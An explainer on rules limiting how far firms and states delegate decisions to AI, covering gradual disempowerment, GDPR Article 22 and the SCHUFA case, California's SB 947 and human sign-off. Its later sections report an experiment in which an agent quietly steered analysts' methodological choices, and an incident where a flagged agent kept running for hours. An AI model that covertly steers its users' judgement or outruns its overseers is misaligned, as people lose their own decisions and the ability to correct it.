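# Limiting how much decision-making firms and states delegate to AI

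## What it means to delegate a decision, and why anyone would limit it

A delegation limit is any rule or agreement that restricts which decisions, or how many, an organisation may leave to artificial intelligence (AI). Examples would include a law that only a judge may pass sentence, or a pact between banks to have a person approve every large loan. Organisations have used software to help them make decisions for decades, but the question of what to delegate has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Earlier automation worked within fixed actions and workflows, whereas an agent works from loosely worded instructions and has more discretion over how to fulfil them. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such delegation fails, this gives the agent's behaviour more room to depart from what the user expected.

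Some supporters of limits worry about particular mistakes and who answers for them, or about staff forgetting how to do the work. Others fear that if every organisation hands over its decisions to AI, people will end up with little say over the economy and the state.

### Parts and degrees of delegation

A decision, in the sense that matters here, is a choice among options that settles what an organisation will do in a particular case: grant this loan, stop that benefit, hire this applicant. Researchers differ a little on what changes hands when someone delegates one. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, delegation means giving a system the authority to carry out a task. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is wider and takes in responsibility and accountability as well. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, goes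 back to the older, organisational meaning, in which one person authorises another to act within bounds and goes on supervising them. On that view delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it. For anyone writing a limit this is the more useful meaning, because a regulator cannot fine a piece of software. Authority moves to the machine, and people in the organisation keep the duty to answer for it. (Statutes draw their own, narrower lines around what counts as an automated decision.)

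A decision also has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option, and acting on the selection. A designer can automate each one fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others.

The example lender is an invented bank with 1,000,000 loan applications a year and 40 loan officers who work 1,600 hours each. Software can pull an applicant's credit file and bank statements (gathering), estimate the chance that she will default (analysing), choose between approval, refusal and a smaller loan (selecting), then send the contract and pay out the money (acting). Suppose the bank automates everything except selection. Its officers still nominally decide every case, but their combined 64,000 hours a year allow at most 3.84 minutes per application,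 so they will mostly look at the figures the software has prepared. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Here the officer's job has changed from studying applicants to checking scores, and a limit that covers only selection would not prevent that change.

Each part comes in degrees. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a five-level scale they devised for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. At the first level, nicknamed "hands on", an agent performs a single task when a person calls it. At the second, it gives advice and people act. At the third, "eyes on", it carries out several steps under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible, or accompanied by some way to contain the damage. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints in advance and no longer approve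 individual actions. At the fifth, "mind off", people write policy, and agents make and execute decisions within it. The example lender would reach the fourth level if it gave its software a lending budget and a maximum default rate and let it approve loans within those limits.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish this scale of permission from a scale of capability. A firm cannot sensibly allow an AI system to do more than the system is able to do, but it can allow much less, as the researchers did with an agent for data engineering. A delegation limit restricts permission, so it can constrain an organisation however good its software is.

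### The argument from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument for limits with the highest stakes. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want, although nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. A firm needs workers, who can strike, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

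If AI takes over the work and the judgement, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate influence over them weakens. A strike, for example, has little force when software can do the strikers' jobs. Institutions already reward some outcomes that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would. The loss of influence then spreads from one institution to another, as when firms that have grown rich on automation lobby against restrictions on it. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think that this could be irreversible and could even lead to human extinction. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

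Nobody has tested this chain of reasoning as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions' dependence on people is hard to recognise because no one has seen a society without it. Their closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens than a state that has to tax them. The comparison supports the link between needing people and listening to them, but it is incomplete because an oil state still relies on human police and officials.

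*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for a good part of the work, people would keep much of their leverage. The economist Tyler Cowen has also disputed the gradual disempowerment paper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the paper, reads Cowen as assuming that people will own, and therefore control, every AI system. He replies that many owners will let their systems run autonomously because that is more efficient. The dispute depends largely on whether owning a system means controlling it. The shareholders of the example lender would own its software and collect the profits even if nobody at the bank had looked at a loan for years.

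### Why one organisation cannot hold back alone

Kulveit and colleagues expect a bank to automate its decisions even if its directors accept the whole argument for limiting delegation. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against rivals willing to cede control, perhaps to the point where they could no longer compete. Investors would prefer companies that can grow by copying software to companies that must spend years training people. States face similar pressure from rival states, in defence and in economic planning. Automation also tempts states because automated officials do not take bribes, build power bases of their own or challenge orders out of conviction. If a country held back, the most powerful economies might end up belonging to the states whose citizens had the least influence.

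Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a related problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Each of N identical firms chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI, while a friction k makes each further task harder to convert. Laid-off workers spend less, so each automated task also reduces demand by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income workers spend on the sector's goods, and η is the share of lost income they recover elsewhere. All N firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N. Each firm therefore earns most by automating a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whatever its rivals do. If the firms could choose together, they would automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

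In the paper's illustrative example, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30% of what they lose. If we also assume ten firms and a friction equal to one wage, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. The paper's profit formula gives the following results for a single firm, as a change from a world without automation, in per cent of one wage per task.

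| The firm's choice | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Automate 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| Automate 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

The lower row pays better in both columns, so every firm ends up with 1.2 when each could have had 6.1. A firm that shows restraint alone does worse than if nobody had automated. For the same reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would enforce itself. They compare six remedies, including universal basic income and retraining, and find that only a tax on each automated task removes the excess automation. The six don't include a legally enforced cap. By the same arithmetic, a cap of 35% would hold the firms at their joint optimum if someone could measure the automated share (the fraction of work or decisions that AI does) and punish breaches.

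The model is about jobs and spending, however, not authority over decisions. A bank can dismiss half its officers and keep a person involved in every decision, or keep all its officers and let software decide. The result also depends on competition, since a monopolist in the model bears the whole loss of demand and does not over-automate. The case for limits can still borrow the model's structure, in which each organisation gains but all of them may lose.

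Delegating a decision often benefits the person who receives it. If a careful human decision on a loan takes an hour, the example lender's 40 officers can reach 64,000 applicants a year, and the other 936,000 wait. Software could answer all of them within the day. Mateescu worries that repeated delegation wears down people's capacity to judge, but accepts that it is often necessary when work is complex or high in volume. Kulveit and colleagues grant that a heavily automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, but they argue that people can grow richer while their influence shrinks, so good results in each case may hide that loss. They may be right, but a limit still makes some identifiable applicants worse off now to prevent a harm that is spread over everybody and may never happen. That trade-off looks more reasonable for a few important decisions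 than for a million loans, and it gets harder to defend if AI comes to decide better than people do.

### Delegation compared with computing power

Some governments already restrict exports of computing power, or compute, to rivals. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why it suits regulation. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer. Their output is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them.

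Delegation has none of these advantages. The example lender alone makes about 2,700 loan decisions a day, and no satellite image or power bill would reveal whether a person or software made them. The software can be copied and may be small. Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute rules exempt small-scale computing, which would probably include a credit-scoring model. A harder problem is that the same model on the same chips can advise a loan officer one day and make the decisions the next. The bank only has to change a permission, and a meter on its computers would show no difference.

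Compute limits also have weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and hardware get more out of the same budget, that some narrow models are dangerous at low compute, and that firms have reasons to evade controls. Still, limiting compute is much easier than limiting how AI is used. Mowshowitz considers limiting use a far harder problem than pausing development, and asks how people who doubt the world could agree to a pause can expect it to agree on limiting use.

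A bank's software can make a million decisions from a small number of settings, such as the score above which it approves a loan without an officer. An inspector who can read those settings and the logs behind them does not need to watch each decision. But she has to be inside the bank, with the right to look, whereas a compute regulator can see much of what it needs to know from outside.

### Five tests for a limit

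Because delegation is hard to observe, the wording of a limit matters a great deal. Five questions help distinguish a rule that would constrain the example lender from one that would only appear in its compliance manual.

1. Can the rule's author define the restricted thing? Zheng and colleagues want criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and two inspectors could easily disagree about both "major" and "primarily".

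2. Does the restricted thing leave a record? Mateescu argues that people must be able to reconstruct what a system did and under whose authority. The bank's logs can show that an officer clicked "approve" at 10:14. They cannot show whether she had thought about it.

3. Is there a party to hold responsible? A supplier built the model, a risk manager set the threshold, and an officer confirmed the refusal. A rule that does not choose among them, or name the bank itself, gives each a reason to point at the others.

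4. Does the limit resist gaming? Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it, in letter or in spirit. Mowshowitz imagines one cheap method, in which a person agrees to act as a sock puppet for an AI system and signs whatever it proposes.

5. Does the limit survive better AI? Zheng and colleagues advise against definitions that rest on particular models or benchmarks, which go out of date, and prefer ones that rest on observable behaviour and on who has the authority to decide. Suppose that a rule requires an officer to review every case in which the software is less accurate than she is. The rule lapses, without anyone repealing it, on the day the software overtakes her.

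## When a decision counts as made by AI

Every limit on delegation needs a trigger, the condition that brings a decision under the limit. "Made by AI" is too vague, because in most organisations software and staff each do part of the work. Laws, drafts and court cases contain four other wordings. A limit can apply when a decision is made solely by AI, relies primarily on AI, draws strongly on AI, or is made by a person with any help from AI.

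To compare them, suppose the example lender's software scores all 1,000,000 applications. It approves 700,000 and refuses 200,000 without any officer looking at them, and sends the remaining 100,000, the borderline cases, to the 40 officers. The officers see the score and a recommendation, spend about 38 minutes on each case, and follow the recommendation in 95,000 of them.

| Trigger | Decisions it covers | What the lender would have to change |
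|---|---|---|
| Solely | The 900,000 that no officer sees | Involve an officer in each, or qualify for an exception |
| Drawing strongly | Those 900,000, and probably the borderline cases too, because officers nearly always follow the score | Also show that a low score often does not lead to refusal |
| Primarily | Those 900,000, and each borderline case in which the score counted most | Also record what each officer relied on, and check the score in the cases where it counted most |
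| Assisted | All 1,000,000 | Do whatever the rule demands in every case, or stop scoring |

"Drawing strongly" comes from a case in which judges looked at what usually happened to people with low scores, so an inspector applying it would study the full set of cases. California applies "primarily" to one decision at a time, so the inspector would have to find out why a particular officer refused a particular applicant.

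### "Solely": Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, uses the narrowest wording. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot says the right applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests only on automated processing, and has serious effects. Granting or refusing a loan is serious enough.

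In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and protects people who have never invoked it, according to a summary by the Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A bank therefore has to comply even if no applicant objects, although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject" to certain automated decisions.

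The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation has extra duties, such as giving people meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

The example lender makes 900,000 decisions a year that meet all three conditions. Unless it qualifies for an exception, it has to involve an officer in each of them. If officers spent two minutes on every one, the work would take 30,000 hours, and the bank would not need to hire anybody. But the time left for each borderline case would fall from 38 minutes to about 20. The bank could therefore escape a "solely" trigger by taking attention away from the cases that most need it. (Whether two minutes amounts to real involvement is a question for the next section.)

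### "Drawing strongly": the SCHUFA judgment

The word "solely" is even harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, collects data on consumers and sells banks creditworthiness scores, but grants no loans itself. After a bank refused someone a loan because of such a score, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score, 85.96%, and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as confidential business information.

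The applicant complained unsuccessfully to Hesse's data protection commissioner, then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score. SCHUFA's obvious reply was that it had decided nothing, since it had no contract with the applicant and the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be the decision. It relied partly on the Wiesbaden court's account, in which the bank drew "strongly" on the scores and an insufficient one led to refusal "in almost all cases". In practice, the score settled the outcome before anyone at the bank dealt with the application.

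The Court also considered what would happen if the score did not count as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it had not calculated the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and interpreted Article 22 to close it.

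The ruling does not outlaw credit scores, but an agency whose scores settle loan applications must qualify for one of the exceptions. Helbing adds that national legislatures may authorise automated decisions but may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of companies and individuals.

If the example lender bought its scores from an agency, that agency would be in SCHUFA's position. If the lender calculates its own scores, the judgment applies less directly, because the Court was dealing with one company that calculated the score and another that used it. The argument about outcomes would still apply, since the lender's officers follow the score in 95% of borderline cases, but the argument about a gap in protection would not, because a bank that calculates a score can explain it.

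An officer's agreement with the software is also weak evidence of reliance on it. Suppose that an officer and the software each make the right choice in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 90.5% of cases even if the officer never sees the software's recommendation. A careful officer with a good tool may therefore agree with it almost as often as a careless one who copies it. An inspector could learn more by having officers decide a random sample of cases without the recommendation. If they matched the software in 80% of those cases, and in 95% of the cases where they saw the recommendation, the recommendation would be changing their decision in at least 15% of cases.

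Genicot welcomes the ruling, but points out on Verfassungsblog that whether a score is a decision now depends on what the buyer does with it. If an agency sells the same score to the example lender, which refuses everyone below 80%, and to a rival bank whose officers weigh it alongside a dozen other facts, the agency has made a decision about the lender's applicant but not about the rival's. Yet it has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score. The buyers can include employers and insurers as well as lenders.

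He suggests that the law could treat every score a credit agency produces as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar effect because it makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. Such a rule would cover some scores that hardly influence anyone, but an agency would know its duties without having to investigate its customers.

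### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The amendment would also relax the test for the contract exception.

On a strict reading of that test, software-only decisions are necessary for a contract only if there is no other workable way to decide. The example lender might argue that its 40 officers cannot study 1,000,000 applications. A regulator could answer that another 585 officers would give every applicant an hour. On the looser reading, the bank's claim would not fail just because people could have made the decision.

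The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, has resisted part of this. By March 2026 its first compromise draft had dropped the weakening of Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April the Council's presidency circulated a second draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new draft keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but moves the looser test into recital 38, which states that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also have been made with human involvement.

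Recitals are the explanatory passages that accompany EU laws. They can influence how judges interpret an article, but they do not bind as articles do, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains in a critique of the Council's approach. Under the April draft, the example lender could cite recital 38 in its defence, but a court would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

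The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The April draft does not fully match that position. For example, the presidency proposed in April deleting a clause on the lawful processing of personal data for AI, but the October text includes such a clause, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

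The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, in which the Austrian privacy group noyb uses the amendments to rank members on their support for privacy. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations between the two institutions will start once Parliament has a position. Until they agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

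### From "assisted" to "primarily": California's SB 947

California's legislature changed its test for when a decision counts as made by AI while it was drafting a single law. The effort began with SB 7, a 2025 bill that its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill covered employers' use of automated systems to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss workers, Law360 reported. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, according to an editor's note by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology vendor, reports that he thought the bill was too broad and duplicated existing rules.

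Senator Jerry McNerney, who had written SB 7, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026. It left out hiring and promotion. Like the final law, it prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A second rule covered cases in which a person and a system both play a part, and the legislature weakened that rule twice.

In an early draft, summarised in a California Legislature bill analysis, the rule applied whenever an employer used a system's output to "assist" in such a decision. A human reviewer then had to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information. Senator Jerry McNerney's office likewise promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. In a later version, also analysed by the Legislature, the rule applied only if the employer "primarily relies" on the output,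 but it still required the independent investigation.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), keeps "primarily relies" and drops the investigation requirement. The employer must direct a human to "corroborate the decision", using either the same data that the system collected or used, or other evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

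SB 947 protects employees, so it would affect the example lender only when the bank disciplines or dismisses its own staff. Suppose software gives a loan officer a low productivity score because she closes nine files a day and her colleagues close fourteen. Under the early draft, a reviewer would have had to investigate independently, and might have learned that her manager gives her the most complicated applications. Under the enacted law, the reviewer can open the system's log, count nine files a day and confirm the score. This check could catch a miscount or a mix-up with another employee, but it would be much less likely to show that the score measured the wrong thing.

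The change was large, but the early wording would have been very demanding as a general rule. If a similar rule covered lending, each of the 1,000,000 applications would need an independent investigation, because the software scores them all. At an hour each, the bank would need 625 officers. "Assisted" is the easiest trigger to check, since a log can show whether the software produced an output for a case. But it covers so many decisions that organisations can only manage a light duty, such as telling people that AI played a part. A heavy duty is more realistic with a narrower trigger, though California's final text pairs a narrower trigger with a fairly light duty.

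CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which compares the successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced a right to a copy of twelve months of data with a right to a description of the data. The final text refers to "employees" where earlier versions had "workers", and its main rules no longer mention "deactivation", the term that gig-work platforms use for closing a worker's account. These two changes probably leave many gig workers outside the law.

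The Assembly passed the bill by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Employers must also give employees written notice when they have primarily relied on a system. Public descriptions of the law can mislead. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, still described a duty to verify whenever employers use AI "to assist", which is broader than the text the legislature had just approved.

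### What "primarily" could mean

As The National Law Review points out, the California law does not define "primarily relies", and courts will probably have to settle its meaning. At least three readings are plausible. An employer might rely primarily on an AI output if the output counted for more than any other single factor, if it counted for more than all the other factors together, or if the decision would have been different without it.

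These readings can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a manager at the example lender dismisses an officer and says the decision was based 40% on the software's score, 30% on customer complaints and 30% on a supervisor's review. The score was the largest single factor, but it counted for less than half of the total. If the complaints and the review would have been enough for dismissal, the score also made no difference to the outcome. The manager then relied primarily on AI under one reading but not under the other two. Real managers don't assign percentages to the factors they consider, and one who wants to avoid the corroboration duty has a reason to remember the score as a minor factor.

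The law's rules on proof partly compensate for this. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. The vague word "primarily" therefore matters only after someone has shown that AI played some part, which is easy to check. An employer that keeps no record of its reasons will struggle to prove that the score was secondary.

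Careless drafting may weaken this advantage. The clause on proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase apparently left over from an earlier version, and mentions dismissal only later in the same sentence. The National Law Review reads the clause as covering dismissals, which seems sensible, but an employer's lawyer could dispute it.

### Three hard cases

An organisation can involve people in its decisions and still let software determine most of the outcomes. The following arrangements are common enough that anyone setting a limit should decide in advance how to treat them.

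The example lender advertises a vacancy for a loan officer and receives 500 applications. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top ten, and she chooses one. If the decision is "whom to hire", a person made it with some help from AI. If there is a separate decision about each applicant, software alone rejected 490 people. Article 22 supports the second view because it concerns decisions about an individual, and so does the SCHUFA reasoning, since a low rank led to rejection in every case. SB 947 would not apply, because it does not cover hiring. A limit should count decisions by the person affected, because counting them by vacancy would miss nearly everything the software did.

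Decisions that take effect by default raise a different problem. Suppose the software refuses 200,000 applications in a year, the lender's officers have 24 hours to change each refusal before it takes effect, and they open only 2,000 of the files. Article 22 depends on what a decision was based on, and an unused power to change a refusal contributes nothing to it. On that reading, the 198,000 refusals that no officer opened were solely automated, although the lender could claim otherwise because an officer had the power to change each one. The 2,000 that officers opened are harder to classify, because an officer may have studied the file or only glanced at it. A clear trigger would therefore refer to what a person did in the case, and the lender's records would have to show it.

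The most difficult arrangement is one in which AI chooses which cases people see. The lender does this when it sends only borderline applications to its officers. If the software wrongly decides 1% of the 900,000 cases it keeps, 9,000 applicants receive a mistaken decision that no officer sees. A "solely" trigger at least covers those cases, since the software also decides them.

A rule limited to decisions based solely on AI would not cover a bank that used AI only to choose whom to investigate. For example, software might pick five of the bank's 40 officers for a misconduct audit. A manager then examines their files herself, finds solid evidence against one of them and dismisses him. She did not rely solely on AI, and the bank could argue that she did not rely primarily on it either, because her evidence came from the files. Only a rule that covers AI-assisted decisions would clearly apply.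 Yet a colleague who had done the same thing kept his job because the software did not select him.

A limit could address this by treating the selection of cases as a decision in its own right. For example, it could require the bank to choose two of the five audits at random. The manager would then sometimes examine officers whom the software had not selected, and after several years the bank could estimate how much misconduct the software misses.

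## Requiring a human to approve each decision

A sign-off rule requires a human to approve a decision before it takes effect. It is probably the most familiar limit on delegation, and people often mean something like it when they ask for a "human in the loop". But the phrase can also describe two weaker arrangements, in which software makes the decision and a person either can override it or reviews it only if someone appeals.

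### Approval, override and appeal

Under a sign-off rule, the example lender's 40 officers would have to act on all 1,000,000 applications. If they heard only appeals, and the software refused 200,000 applicants and 5% of them appealed, the officers could spend more than six hours on each of the 10,000 appeals. But appeals help only people who suspect a mistake and have the time to pursue it, and nobody appeals when the bank approves a loan it should have refused.

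EU law already requires appeals in some cases as a substitute for human approval. When a company uses the contract or consent exception to Article 22 of the GDPR to make a decision by software alone, it must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A power to override is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. If the example lender's software worked around the clock, it would make about 285 loan decisions in that time. The lender could easily reverse a mistaken refusal but might never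 recover money it had paid out.

The delay grows when many alarms go off at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week, as Anthropic's do. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost two years, although staff could presumably speed up in an emergency. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists a similar concern about AI agents, that oversight becomes overloaded faster than humans can intervene.

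### Article 14 and Canada's directive

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence.

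The article requires human approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 14 will cover the example lender's system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. From December 2027, the lender's officers will need a working means of overriding the software, but Article 14 will not oblige them to open every file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, complain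 that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, bases the human's role on a decision's potential impact. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible, while Level IV decisions have very high impact and irreversible effects. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

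The directive does not apply to private banks, but the example lender could also grade its decisions and have officers make only the high-graded ones. If 50,000 of its 1,000,000 applications were for mortgages and the rest for smaller loans, officers who decided only the mortgages could spend about 77 minutes on each. But a bank that grades its own decisions would be tempted to grade them low, because a high grade is expensive. Canada requires departments to publish their assessments, so outsiders can object to a doubtful grade.

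### How much time each approval gets

Without such a division, the officers' time per application would fall from 3.84 minutes (230 seconds) to 23 seconds if the number of applications rose tenfold and the bank hired nobody. The table shows how many officers the bank would need for different review times, assuming they only review applications.

| Time per application | Officers for 1,000,000 applications | Officers for 10,000,000 applications |
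|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 0.2 | 2 |
| 23 seconds | 4 | 40 |
| 230 seconds | 40 | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 104 | 1,042 |
| 38 minutes | 396 | 3,958 |

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it, and passed mismatches to doctors, who could sign off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment of routine claims, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, though patients could still receive the bill. According to ProPublica, Cigna had once estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

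Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping, or approving what the machine proposed without forming their own judgement. At their pace of about 1.2 seconds per decision, one loan officer could approve all 1,000,000 of the lender's applications in 333 hours, about a fifth of her working year. The lender would then comply with a rule that required only that a human approve each decision.

Reviewers of AI agents face the same shortage of time, because an agent can produce text and code faster than anyone can read it. Anthropic researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

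### What reviewers do when they have time

More time may not solve the problem. On 27 October 2026 three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, published an experiment called *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without it. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

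The analysts made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence contradicted it.

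The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. The agent's preferences were random, so agreement would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence.

Analysts who had stated a view before the agent gave its own changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% mentioned their source. 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

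These analysts spent a median of 65 minutes on the task and could give reasons for their choices, so they were not rubber-stamping as Cigna's doctors were. An inspector who checked their times and read their explanations would probably conclude that they had reviewed the agent's work properly.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that formal human approval may not guarantee a human decision. The result is strong, but it does not measure how often people approve bad proposals, since both options in each choice were reasonable. The researchers also deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual and tested only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Analysts who used the agent finished faster than those who did not, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without it. That comparison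 is weak because the eleven had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average.

The agent had much less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. According to Mediafax, the researchers thought this was because analysts could compare their numerical results with a threshold for the programme's success. (The agent may still have affected those results through the earlier choices.) This suggests that sign-off works better when the reviewer has a fixed criterion to check. For example, a loan officer would find it much easier to check that repayments would stay below a third of an applicant's income than to resist a well-argued opinion that the applicant is "reliable".

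People do not always defer to AI. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants could delegate a task fully, verify the AI's work or reject its help. They verified its work in 59% of trials, rejected its help in 29% and delegated fully in 12%. Even when they expressed high trust in the system, they kept control 79% of the time. But someone who verifies the AI's work can still miss an error in it. People may also become less willing to verify after doing it repeatedly. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who use AI agents receive so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to them.

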